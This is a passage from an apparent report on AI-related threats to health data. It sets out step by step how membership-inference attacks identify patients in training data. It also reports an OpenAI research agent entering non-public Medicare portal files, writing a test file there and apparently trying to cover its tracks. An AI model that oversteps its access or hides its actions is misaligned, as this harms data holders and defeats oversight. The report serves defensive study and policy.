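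Fraud is the most plausible motive. Mirsky and colleagues describe a person adding an injury to their own scan to claim insurance, and RSNA warns of lawsuits over fractures that never happened. This kind of fraud may not require breaking into a hospital, and it doesn't harm anyone's treatment. Insurers would lose money first, and patients with real injuries might then have to provide more proof. Hidden instructions could also be used for fraud if insurers let language models assess claims.

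A criminal could also extort a hospital by altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones. Even if the threat was a bluff, the hospital would have to pay or recheck every recent scan. Signatures would help because the hospital could check all its signed scans automatically. But gangs already make money by locking files and stealing records, so they have little reason to try something harder.

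Sabotage would do the most harm to patients, but there is the least evidence that anyone has a motive for it. The papers suggest attackers ranging from states that want to remove a political leader to drug companies that want doctors to prescribe their products. For most of them, the risk of prosecution would far outweigh the gain. The most likely exception is a state preparing for a conflict, because a backdoor could stay unused in hospital software for years, as Abtahi points out.

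### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals have staff who can test a medical model for weaknesses. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked whether AI agents could do this testing. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions for an audit, and had to write all the code itself. The audited models either diagnosed breast tumours from measurements or predicted which intensive-care patients would die.

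In the audit, the agent measured how much small, deliberate changes to a patient's data reduced the model's accuracy, and how far a record had to change before the prediction flipped. It checked whether predicted risks matched outcomes, for example whether about 70% of patients with a predicted 70% risk of death did die. It also tried membership inference, which is working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. It then combined the results into one score.

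| Agent | Audits completed correctly | Cost of all 18 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

The best agents completed an audit for under a dollar, and stronger models have since appeared. GPT-4o sometimes stopped too early or handed in an empty file, which a hospital would notice. It also made an arithmetic error when combining the results, which is worse because a hospital could mistake the wrong score for a correct one. Repeating the audit with a second agent would catch many such errors and cost very little.

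The experiment shows that agents can follow an audit plan, but not that they can find weaknesses the plan leaves out, because the instructions spelled out each test step by step. The tests did not cover poisoning or hidden instructions, and the models under test worked from tables of numbers, not scans. Eniolade also devised the scoring system, which outside researchers had not reviewed. A hospital could therefore learn little from a good score about most of the attacks that Mirsky, Alber and Clusmann demonstrated.

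The audit is dual-use, since three of its four parts are attacks on the model. The hospital has some advantage because it already holds the model and the patient data, which an outsider would first have to get access to. The hospital also has to make sure that the agent does not send patients' records to its developer's servers during the audit.

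## Identifying patients from trained medical models

An attacker can learn something about a patient from a medical model without changing the model or any scan. Eniolade's audits included membership inference, which tests whether a model reveals whose records it was trained on. Developers usually remove patients' names from the data before training, but that does not prevent membership inference.

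### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification is the removal of names and other direct identifiers from patient records. American rules list 18 types of information to remove, according to the review *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem*. Diagnoses, test results and scans stay in because researchers need them, but a particular combination may be unique to one person. The review cites work in which attackers with only rough knowledge of a person found that person's record, even though the publisher had altered the data before release.

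Scans are hard to anonymize. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller et al., 2024) cites research showing that chest X-rays of the same patient are trivial to match. Someone with a patient's named X-ray could therefore find that patient's other X-rays, and the diagnoses attached to them, in a collection with the names removed.

A hospital that shares a trained model instead of patient records can still expose information about patients, because training adjusts the model's numbers to fit the records, and some detail about individuals can remain. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* reports that medical language models can reproduce details of particular patients, and that language models memorise rare passages much more often than common ones. A program that only scores X-rays cannot reproduce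 a chart, but its scores can differ between X-rays used in its training and other X-rays.

### How membership inference works

A model usually gives a more confident prediction for a record it trained on than for a similar one that is new to it. A single confident prediction proves little, since some X-rays are simply easy to read. The attacker needs to know what the model would have predicted without that record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood-ratio attack to answer this:

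1. The attacker gets hold of the person's record, such as a chest X-ray and its diagnosis.
2. The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
3. Each of these models scores the record, which gives one range of scores for models that trained on it and another for models that did not.
4. The target model scores the same record.
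5. The attacker divides the likelihood of that score in the first range by its likelihood in the second. The result is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the attacker's models give the record an average score of 3 if they were trained on it and 2 if they were not, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. A score of 2.9 from the target model is then about five times as likely if the record was in its training data than if it was not.

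Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, use a formula that measures how exposed a record is:

Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²)]

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ turns the result into a probability. In the example, the formula gives a 92% chance that a model trained on the record scores it higher than a model trained without it. A value of 50% would be no better than guessing.

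The probability that a flagged person was in the training data also depends on the prior, which is the probability before the attack. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people (1%) are in the training data. An attack with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate flags 900 of those 1,000 people and 99 of the other 99,000. Being flagged therefore raises a person's probability of having been in the data from 1% to about 90%.

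With the same hit rate and 10% false alarms, the attack would wrongly flag 9,900 people, and a flag would raise the probability that a person was in the training data to only 8%. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for judging attacks by how many people in the training data they find at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. Average accuracy, the usual measure, does not show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence.

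### Near-certain identification of a few patients

In *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) applied membership inference to models trained on real clinical data and measured each patient's risk separately. They used seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and health records. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that one dataset contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays.

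The attack was nearly perfect against some patients, even where its average accuracy was barely better than guessing. For example, an attacker who is certain about 50 patients out of 10,000 and guesses about the rest has an average accuracy of 50.25%. An auditor who checked only the average would approve the model, leaving those 50 patients unprotected.

In an experiment that Askari and Golnari published in November 2026, the number of highly exposed patients rose substantially with model capacity, which is roughly the amount of detail a model can store. They took an existing program that turns chest X-rays into lists of numbers and trained small classifiers on its output. They trained 200 copies of each type of classifier, each copy on a random half of 10,500 patients. The table gives results from one run on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Diagnostic accuracy is measured by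 AUROC, the chance that the model scores an X-ray with a given finding higher than one without it, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Classifier | Diagnostic accuracy (AUROC) | Attack score, all patients together | Patients with an attack score of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 77.9% | 69.4% | 1.4% |
| Larger, 5 passes through the data | 77.0% | 69.4% | 2.9% |
| Larger, 30 passes through the data | 77.0% | 90.7% | 59.3% |

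The larger classifier, trained for a long time, exposed about 40 times as many patients as the simple one and was no better at diagnosis. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 12.6% of the patients in the larger classifier's training data and 3.0% of those in the simple one's. For someone with a 1% prior probability of being in the training data, being flagged would raise that probability to about 56% with the larger classifier and 23% with the simple one.

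The CheXpert figures are probably near the upper end, because the underlying program was itself trained on CheXpert images. On a second collection, the share of highly exposed patients rose from 1.4% to 16.9%. Askari and Golnari also scored each patient by their most exposed X-ray, so people with many X-rays look more exposed partly by chance. A developer could apparently avoid much of the exposure, with little drawback, by choosing a simpler model or stopping training earlier.

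### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues found higher risk for groups that were under-represented in the data, whether by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or the way a scan was taken. A model trained on thousands of similar patients barely changes when one more is added, but if only three patients have a certain condition, each has a visible effect on the model.

Askari and Golnari found that removing information about race, age and sex from what the model uses does not solve this problem. A patient's exposure was almost unrelated to how clearly the program's output revealed their race, age or sex. The attack score for the larger classifier was 90.7% before they erased most of the easily readable demographic information and 91.3% after. Patients with several findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data were more exposed, but all the measured characteristics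 together left most of the differences between patients unexplained.

This is compatible with the earlier audit. Askari and Golnari note that the higher risk in some groups partly reflects their size, and people in a small group are more likely to have unusual records. A patient from a minority group may therefore face a higher risk even if the model has no information about race. Erasing the demographic information did make the classifiers fairer. One set of models wrongly called sick people healthy at different rates in patients under 40 and in the largest age group, and erasure shrank that gap from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4.

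Small training sets carry a similar risk. Eniolade notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise a lot. This may affect many products. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite a finding that most FDA-approved AI algorithms were trained on fewer than 1,000 cases.

### What the attacker needs and what membership reveals

Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's senior researchers, lists three requirements for such an attack in the Technical University of Munich press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). The attacker needs access to the model, for example through a hospital's network. They also need the patient's data, perhaps from an earlier cyberattack, and computers running models trained on the same type of data.

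The second requirement is the strongest reason to doubt that the attack matters, because an attacker who already has someone's medical record may have little left to learn. Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* why someone with a dozen of a patient's laboratory results would "need to attack a large foundation model for more."

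Finding out that a patient's record was in a model's training data tells an attacker something new when the patients were chosen for a trait that the record doesn't show. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test may not show that someone has cancer, but if it was in that model's training data, the person almost certainly had it. Membership in the training data reveals very little when a model was trained on a broad population, and it adds little to an X-ray that already shows a tumour.

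Moritz Knolle, who led the audit, describes a hypothetical former cancer patient who applies for private insurance years after recovering. An attacker has found that the patient's data was used to train a tumour model, the information reaches the insurer, and the patient pays more without learning why. In these studies, researchers tested the attacks on models they had trained themselves, and none of the studies reports a criminal using such an attack.

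Most criminals would find it easier to sell or publish a stolen record than to train dozens of models. An attack on a particular person is more plausible, for instance by an insurer's data supplier or someone investigating a politician. Knowing something about the person beforehand would help the attacker. If a cancer centre trained a model on 2,000 patients from a region of one million people, the chance that a random resident's data was used is 0.2%, and a positive result from the strong attack in the earlier example would raise it to 64%. If the attacker knows that the person visited that centre, the initial chance might be 20%, and the same result would raise it to more than 99%.

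### Telling a leak from a good guess

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, examines whether a leak from a model trained on coded health records would harm a real patient. Such models predict what comes next in a patient's history. The researchers point out that a useful model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient's record was in the training data and included the disease.

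They devised six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on a public collection of hospital records. In one test, they gave the model part of a patient's record without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, then had it generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. The table shows how many patients they flagged, with the share who had the diagnosis in brackets.

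| Information given to the model | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic details such as age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes in the record | 6 (35%) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 50 codes in the record | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

The model revealed nothing to someone who knew only a patient's age. Even when given 50 codes, it identified only 11% of the patients with a mental health diagnosis and 2% of those with an infectious disease. This supports Ghassemi's point that an attacker needs a lot of information to learn a little more. But wrong flags can also do harm, because an employer or insurer who saw the result might not check it. More than half of the patients flagged for an infectious disease did not have one.

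A model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. For one patient, the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls and no other obvious sign, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. To test for memorisation, the researchers changed personal details such as age and ran the model again. If the diagnosis disappears after a small change, the model has probably memorised one person's data. In the two cases the paper shows in detail, predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

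The team also tried membership inference on 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference between patients who were in the training data and those who were not. This is weak reassurance because they tested only one model and used a simpler attack, which does not compare the target with models trained with and without the record. They also analyzed all patients together, which is how earlier studies missed the few highly exposed people in Knolle's datasets. Their tests are most useful for deciding which leaks matter, and a developer could combine them with an audit of each patient's risk.

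### How differential privacy limits what a model reveals

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what a trained model reveals. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training method M that includes some randomness. For every set of possible results O:

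Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

No result may be much more likely with the record than without it. Epsilon (ε), or the privacy budget, sets how much more likely a result may be, and a smaller value means stricter privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, and developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of records.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0, any result is at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely with the record as without it. The likelihood ratio in any membership attack therefore cannot exceed 2.72. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or about 2.7%. Without this limit, the strong attack in the earlier example reached 90%.

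The most common method works during training. At each step, the program calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of that change, averages the changes and adds random noise. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, and training stops when the budget runs out. People can query the finished model any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee, unless the model continues to train on patient data.

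Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of having their own record in the training data. It does not stop a model from learning that a low immune-cell count suggests HIV, because the model would learn this from other patients anyway. The MIT tests are meant to draw the same distinction.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Measurements, including some that Kaissis helped to make, show that differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy, although he said in the TUM press release that it does not affect the model's calculations. In the 2024 study, which he co-wrote, a model trained on 153,502 chest X-rays had an AUROC of 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% with an epsilon of 7.89 and 83.1% with an epsilon of 0.29.

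*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, comparing models first trained on everyday photographs with those first trained on other chest X-rays. The table lists the models' average AUROC and the highest probability, ignoring δ, that any attack could reach from a prior of 1%.

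| Privacy budget (ε) | Highest probability after an attack | Photographs first | Chest X-rays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 66.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 17% | 70.1% | 82.6% |
| 6 | 80% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 99% | 72.6% | 83.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 84.6% | 87.1% |

For models pretrained on X-rays, adding any privacy protection at all caused most of the performance loss. Tightening the privacy budget (epsilon) from 9 to 1 increased the loss by only 0.9 points and changed the guarantee from almost worthless to strong. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and concluded that models generally stay clinically useful with an epsilon near 10 and often lose a lot of accuracy near 1. An epsilon of 10 may well stop the attacks that people can carry out today, because the limit assumes a perfect attacker, but its formal guarantee is very weak.

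Even the smaller loss matters to patients. With an epsilon of 1, the models first trained on X-rays missed about 31 more people in every 1,000 with a given finding and wrongly flagged about 60 more in every 1,000 without it. The models first trained on photographs missed about 121 more in every 1,000 with the finding. Training only a small set of added parameters cut the loss by about half on the two datasets where the researchers tried it.

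Two details make the protection weaker than the table suggests. The guarantee covers each X-ray rather than each patient, so three X-rays of one person at ε = 1 give that person only the protection of ε = 3. Two of the five datasets average more than three X-rays per patient. The better starting point also came from ordinary training on 153,255 X-rays of other patients, whose data was not protected. Protecting those patients as well, with an ε of about 8, lowered the average AUROC at the strictest setting to 77.2%, almost ten points below the best model without privacy.

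### Who loses most accuracy

In the 2026 study, patients aged 70 and over got the least accurate results in 20 of 25 comparisons at the strictest privacy setting. Models tend to be less accurate for older patients even without privacy protection, because these patients often have several conditions and find it harder to hold still for a clear X-ray. For the best models, privacy protection widened the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served age groups only slightly, from 3.9 points to 4.4. The datasets did not record race, so the study could not measure the effect on racial minorities.

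Conditions that were already hard to diagnose also lost more accuracy. In the 2024 study, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs' blood vessels, and by 1.6 for fluid around the right lung. Losses are also large with small datasets. On the smallest dataset in the 2026 study, which had 12,000 training images, models first trained on photographs fell from 88.5% to 59.4%, not far above guessing. A small hospital that trains a model on its own patients could face a similar loss, while a large one has enough data to obscure each patient's contribution.

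Part of the accuracy lost to differential privacy is unavoidable. If ten patients in a dataset have a rare disease, a model can learn to recognise it only if those ten records change the model noticeably, and differential privacy limits how much they can. The patients most exposed to membership inference are therefore often the ones for whom a private model works least well. A developer could leave these patients out of the training data, but this would also remove many of the examples of rare disease.

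### Limiting access to the model

Knolle and colleagues also suggest restricting who can use a model, which does not reduce diagnostic accuracy. An attacker who cannot get the model's predictions has nothing to compare. According to Physics World, hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, so access controls are the protection most patients can realistically expect for now.

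Membership inference needs only a model's predictions, so hiding its inner workings isn't enough. Hospitals have to restrict who can submit a record and see the score. They can require a login, limit the number of queries and keep a log, and doctors would hardly notice. But a criminal with a stolen password, like the one that let attackers into Change Healthcare, has the same access as the doctor it belongs to. Training data can also leak without any attack on the model, through an AI agent or a member of staff.

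Restricted access is a greater obstacle to research. Other hospitals cannot easily check a model they cannot download, and a small hospital without its own data scientists may depend on models that others publish. Once a developer publishes a model as a file, access controls no longer protect the patients in its training data. Differential privacy still protects them because the protection is part of the model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish general chest X-ray models trained with differential privacy, which hospitals could adapt to their own patients. At the strictest privacy setting, such a model performed better on all five datasets in their tests than models first trained on photographs.

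## AI agents and staff as a route to health data

Membership inference requires an attacker, but health organisations also lose control of data without one. In 2026 an AI agent on a research task got into non-public files on an Australian government health site, and a hospital employee in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet of patients to a public AI tool. Neither case involved a criminal, so measures that catch or deter criminals would not have helped.

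### The Medicare portal incident

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (unrelated to the US programme of that name), and publishes figures on its spending through an online portal. In June 2026 an OpenAI research team had an agent look into public spending on medicines.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. It reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body that compiles health statistics. It then tried the Medicare portal, where it reached both public and non-public files.

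This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the US date, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
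| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw and told the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had learned of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese disclosed it publicly | 97 |

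OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 97 days. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour its staff had not intended. The review covered billions of test and training runs, so it is understandable that finding one incident took weeks. It is harder to excuse the four weeks OpenAI took to write to the government after recording the incident.

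OpenAI also chose a poor channel, emailing a mailbox for public reports of security flaws that staff checked once a day. The email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, and nobody noticed it until Friday afternoon. Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and called the method of notification unacceptable, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

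On 24 July, five weeks after the breach, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warned about AI agents. It did so because other OpenAI models had got into Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says it did not yet know about the Medicare portal breach.

### What the agent reached

Australian officials and OpenAI at first seemed to disagree. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of such events, the officials said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate statistics, which describe no individual, and the names of internal files.

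OpenAI's email from two weeks earlier largely settles the matter. In it, the company said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The remaining difference is that OpenAI reported one small file, while the other account refers to an unspecified number.

Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review found no sign of lasting access, deleted data, or access to personal information or passwords. Albanese said much the same but added that investigations were continuing. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible, because they had opposing interests and the government had its own forensic investigation.

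The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that the agent appeared to have tried to cover its tracks, according to an autumn report, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026). If so, the server's logs may be incomplete, and investigators would depend more on OpenAI's record of the run. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), also from the autumn, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The later timeline mentions only one other target, the health statistics institute, where the agent failed.

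Novaknown argued that the rhetoric went further than the established facts, because anyone may download statistics from the portal. This is a fair point about the harm, but the agent did much more than download statistics, and patients were safe mainly because the portal did not hold their records. Services Australia's other systems hold information on about 27.5 million people, according to the national audit office, ANAO. Nothing suggests that the agent could have reached those systems from the portal.

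Persistence and the ability to write code help a research agent find scattered public information, but they also took this agent somewhere it should not have gone. OpenAI therefore cannot remove these abilities without making the agent worse at research. It has to limit where the agent can go and quickly notice when it goes beyond those limits.

### What the inquiries found

White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October. Kwon said new monitoring would let staff stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. The monitoring would have to work fast, since the agent's activity on the portal took about an hour.

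The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also asked the government to review the protection of all its data collections at once.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a separate review within government. According to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, the government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all, but did not release the report then. PM&C's report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, is now public. It concluded that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing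 and method, but called the company's cooperation since then constructive.

The review also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks. Staff were unsure whether an accidental breach by an AI agent was anything new, so for some days they treated it as a technical matter and did not consider its wider implications. PM&C expects more incidents and cited later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of similar events outside Australia.

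The government plans to create a dedicated regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and to legislate in 2027. For now, AI companies have no new obligations. The review recommends only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the review sets no start date.

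### A spreadsheet at Johns Hopkins

In October 2026 Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore began telling patients that an employee had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, reported that the upload affected 3,182 patients and that the hospital was offering them credit monitoring.

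*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) describes a single spreadsheet covering admissions and treatment between May and September. It may have included names, dates of treatment, record numbers, hospital departments, medicines and clinicians' names. The hospital said the spreadsheet held no Social Security numbers or financial account details.

Credit monitoring therefore seems a poor match for the risk, because it detects accounts opened in someone else's name. The sensitive columns here list departments and medicines. A patient's name beside an HIV drug or a psychiatric ward discloses a diagnosis directly, whereas the membership attacks in the previous section needed many trained models to infer one.

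The hospital found the upload during an internal review. It told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company that runs the tool to delete its copy. It is unclear from the published details whether the company kept the data or whether anyone there saw it. On the evidence so far, the hospital lost control of the data, but there is no known misuse.

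In Ontario in 2024, an AI note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. Bettelheim reports that it transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Stempniak (2026) reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York was investigating improper use of patient information in an AI research project.

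### Why staff use unapproved tools

Whatever the Baltimore employee's reason, it is easy to see why staff are tempted to use public chatbots. Sorting 3,000 rows of admissions by hand could take a day, and a chatbot can do it in minutes. Most American doctors now use AI at work, and many use it at home too, so they can open a tool they already know in a browser. A hospital may need months to approve a product, because it has to check the product's security, negotiate a contract and find the money.

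The risk is also hard for employees to see. Uploading a file feels like opening it in another program, but it sends a copy to a company with which the hospital has no agreement. The Imprivata survey that found unapproved AI at 72% of health organisations questioned 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy, who could report only the use they knew about.

### What an approved tool changes

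An approved tool may run on the same AI model as the public one, and the main difference is legal. HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, requires a company that handles patient records for a hospital to sign a contract. The contract limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them and to tell the hospital about a leak. Johns Hopkins could only ask the company to delete the spreadsheet, but a hospital with a contract can insist on it.

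Approval also lets a hospital agree with the supplier on how long it keeps data. A consumer service may store a conversation until the user deletes it, and may use it to train later models unless the user opts out. A hospital can negotiate a contract that bans training on its data and requires the supplier to delete the data within days or not store it at all.

Approved tools can also keep a log, which the hospital controls, of who submitted what and when. When an employee uses a personal account, the main record is their own chat history. Deleting that history limits exposure but destroys the evidence of which patients were in it, so the hospital should copy it first.

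The supplier of an approved tool is one more company that criminals can break into, as they did at Change Healthcare, and an employee can still give the tool more data than the job needs. But mistakes are easier to find and undo with an approved tool, and patients get the legal protection that comes with the contract.

### Patients who share their own records

Many people now give their records to a chatbot themselves. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate part of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and fitness apps. Someone who receives blood results at night can get an explanation at once and bring better questions to the next appointment.

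Whether HIPAA protects a health record depends on which organisation holds it. The law binds health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. If a patient downloads a scan report and uploads it to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually does not cover the chatbot company's copy, though it still covers the hospital's.

HIPAA then no longer limits what the company may do with the information, sets no security standard for it and gives the patient no right to be told of a leak. The US health department, which enforces HIPAA against hospitals, cannot enforce it against the company. HIPAA's conditions on handing records to a court also no longer apply.

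The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can still act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and it has a separate rule on breaches at health apps. A few states, such as Washington, have laws on health data that HIPAA does not cover. Protection therefore depends largely on the company's policy and on where the patient lives. OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT Health that it would not train its main models on conversations there, which is stricter than its default for ordinary chats, but it can change this policy.

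A court can require an AI company to keep chats it has promised to delete. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The case had nothing to do with medicine, but the order covered ordinary consumer chats, including any about a pregnancy or an addiction.

*Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey in which Americans said they were increasingly concerned about their health data. That concern does harm if it keeps people from help they could use. Patients can reduce the risk by removing their name, date of birth and record number before uploading a document, since a chatbot does not need them to explain a cholesterol result. Unlike people who upload their own records, the 3,182 patients in Baltimore had not chosen to share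 theirs.

### Narrower permissions for agents

Hospitals are starting to give AI agents broad access to systems that staff once operated themselves. In the Imprivata survey, 28% of organisations already had agents in routine use and 44% were testing them. Bettelheim describes the worry that such an agent could remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders, either on its own or because an outsider had planted instructions for it.

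Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommended a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent do one task for a limited time. Imprivata sells such controls, but the advice is sound. Suppose an agent prepares insurance requests for 40 patients a day at a hospital with 500,000 records. If its account can open only those 40 charts and expires that evening, a mistake or a hidden instruction can expose 40 patients at most. The same error could expose all 500,000 records if the agent uses a doctor's ordinary login.

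The Australian Signals Directorate gave much the same advice, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. It wants organisations to isolate agents and to give them more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. This takes staff time, because someone has to define permissions for every task, and an agent that lacks a file it needs will stop and wait for a person. A large hospital can do that work, but a rural one with a single IT employee may give an agent too much access or not use one at all.

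Permissions protect an organisation only from agents it has given access to. Services Australia never gave OpenAI's agent an account. It needs the same defences against an outside agent as against a human hacker, and the PM&C review recommended replacing old technology and putting fewer systems on the internet. A public statistics portal has to be online, but the agency can keep it on separate machines from those that hold patients' records.

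Developers can do more, because they control the agent. OpenAI could let research agents practise on stored copies of websites, or limit them to a list of permitted sites. Both would make the training less realistic, and an agent that has never used the live internet may behave worse when it first does. Kwon's monitoring interferes less with research, but it depends on recognising misuse as it happens. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if one of the best-resourced laboratories could not detect this in real time, other organisations should assume that they cannot either.

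### Blocking AI sites

A hospital can block public AI tools on its network and install software that stops files containing record numbers from leaving. The software might well have caught the Baltimore spreadsheet, which had a column of them. It would not catch a doctor who describes a patient in a sentence without a record number.

Blocking websites alone works less well, since staff have phones and new tools appear every week. The Ontario agent arrived through a calendar, so an up-to-date guest list would have helped more than a blocked address. Blocking also harms care when doctors lose a quick way to search the literature. It may make unapproved use harder to find, because employees who break the rule on a personal phone have reason to hide it.

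It is better to offer an approved tool before blocking the others. If a hospital only blocks tools, the employee still has the same spreadsheet to finish by the same deadline. Licences cost money, but so does sending letters to 3,182 people and providing them with credit monitoring.

### Earlier notice

Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal four days after its staff saw OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had reached the right people on 12 August, the agency would probably have confirmed the flaw by about 16 August, a month earlier than it did. Anyone else who found the flaw during that month could have exploited it, perhaps with worse intentions.

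Notifying patients helps them less because they cannot change their medical history. But a patient in Baltimore who knows about the spreadsheet can still be wary of a caller who quotes the right admission date and asks for payment.

A legal reporting deadline would have addressed only the last 29 days of the 83-day delay, because deadlines normally run from the day a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI says it did not discover this one until August. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting. To shorten the first 54 days, a developer has to monitor its agents while they run, which costs more than reporting an incident.

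Very short deadlines would lead companies to report many incidents that turn out to be harmless, adding work for agency staff who are already busy. A brief call to the national cyber security centre, with details to follow, would avoid most of this extra work. The centre could then alert the affected agency directly, without waiting for someone to open a shared mailbox.

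## Security law for hospitals, medical devices and AI

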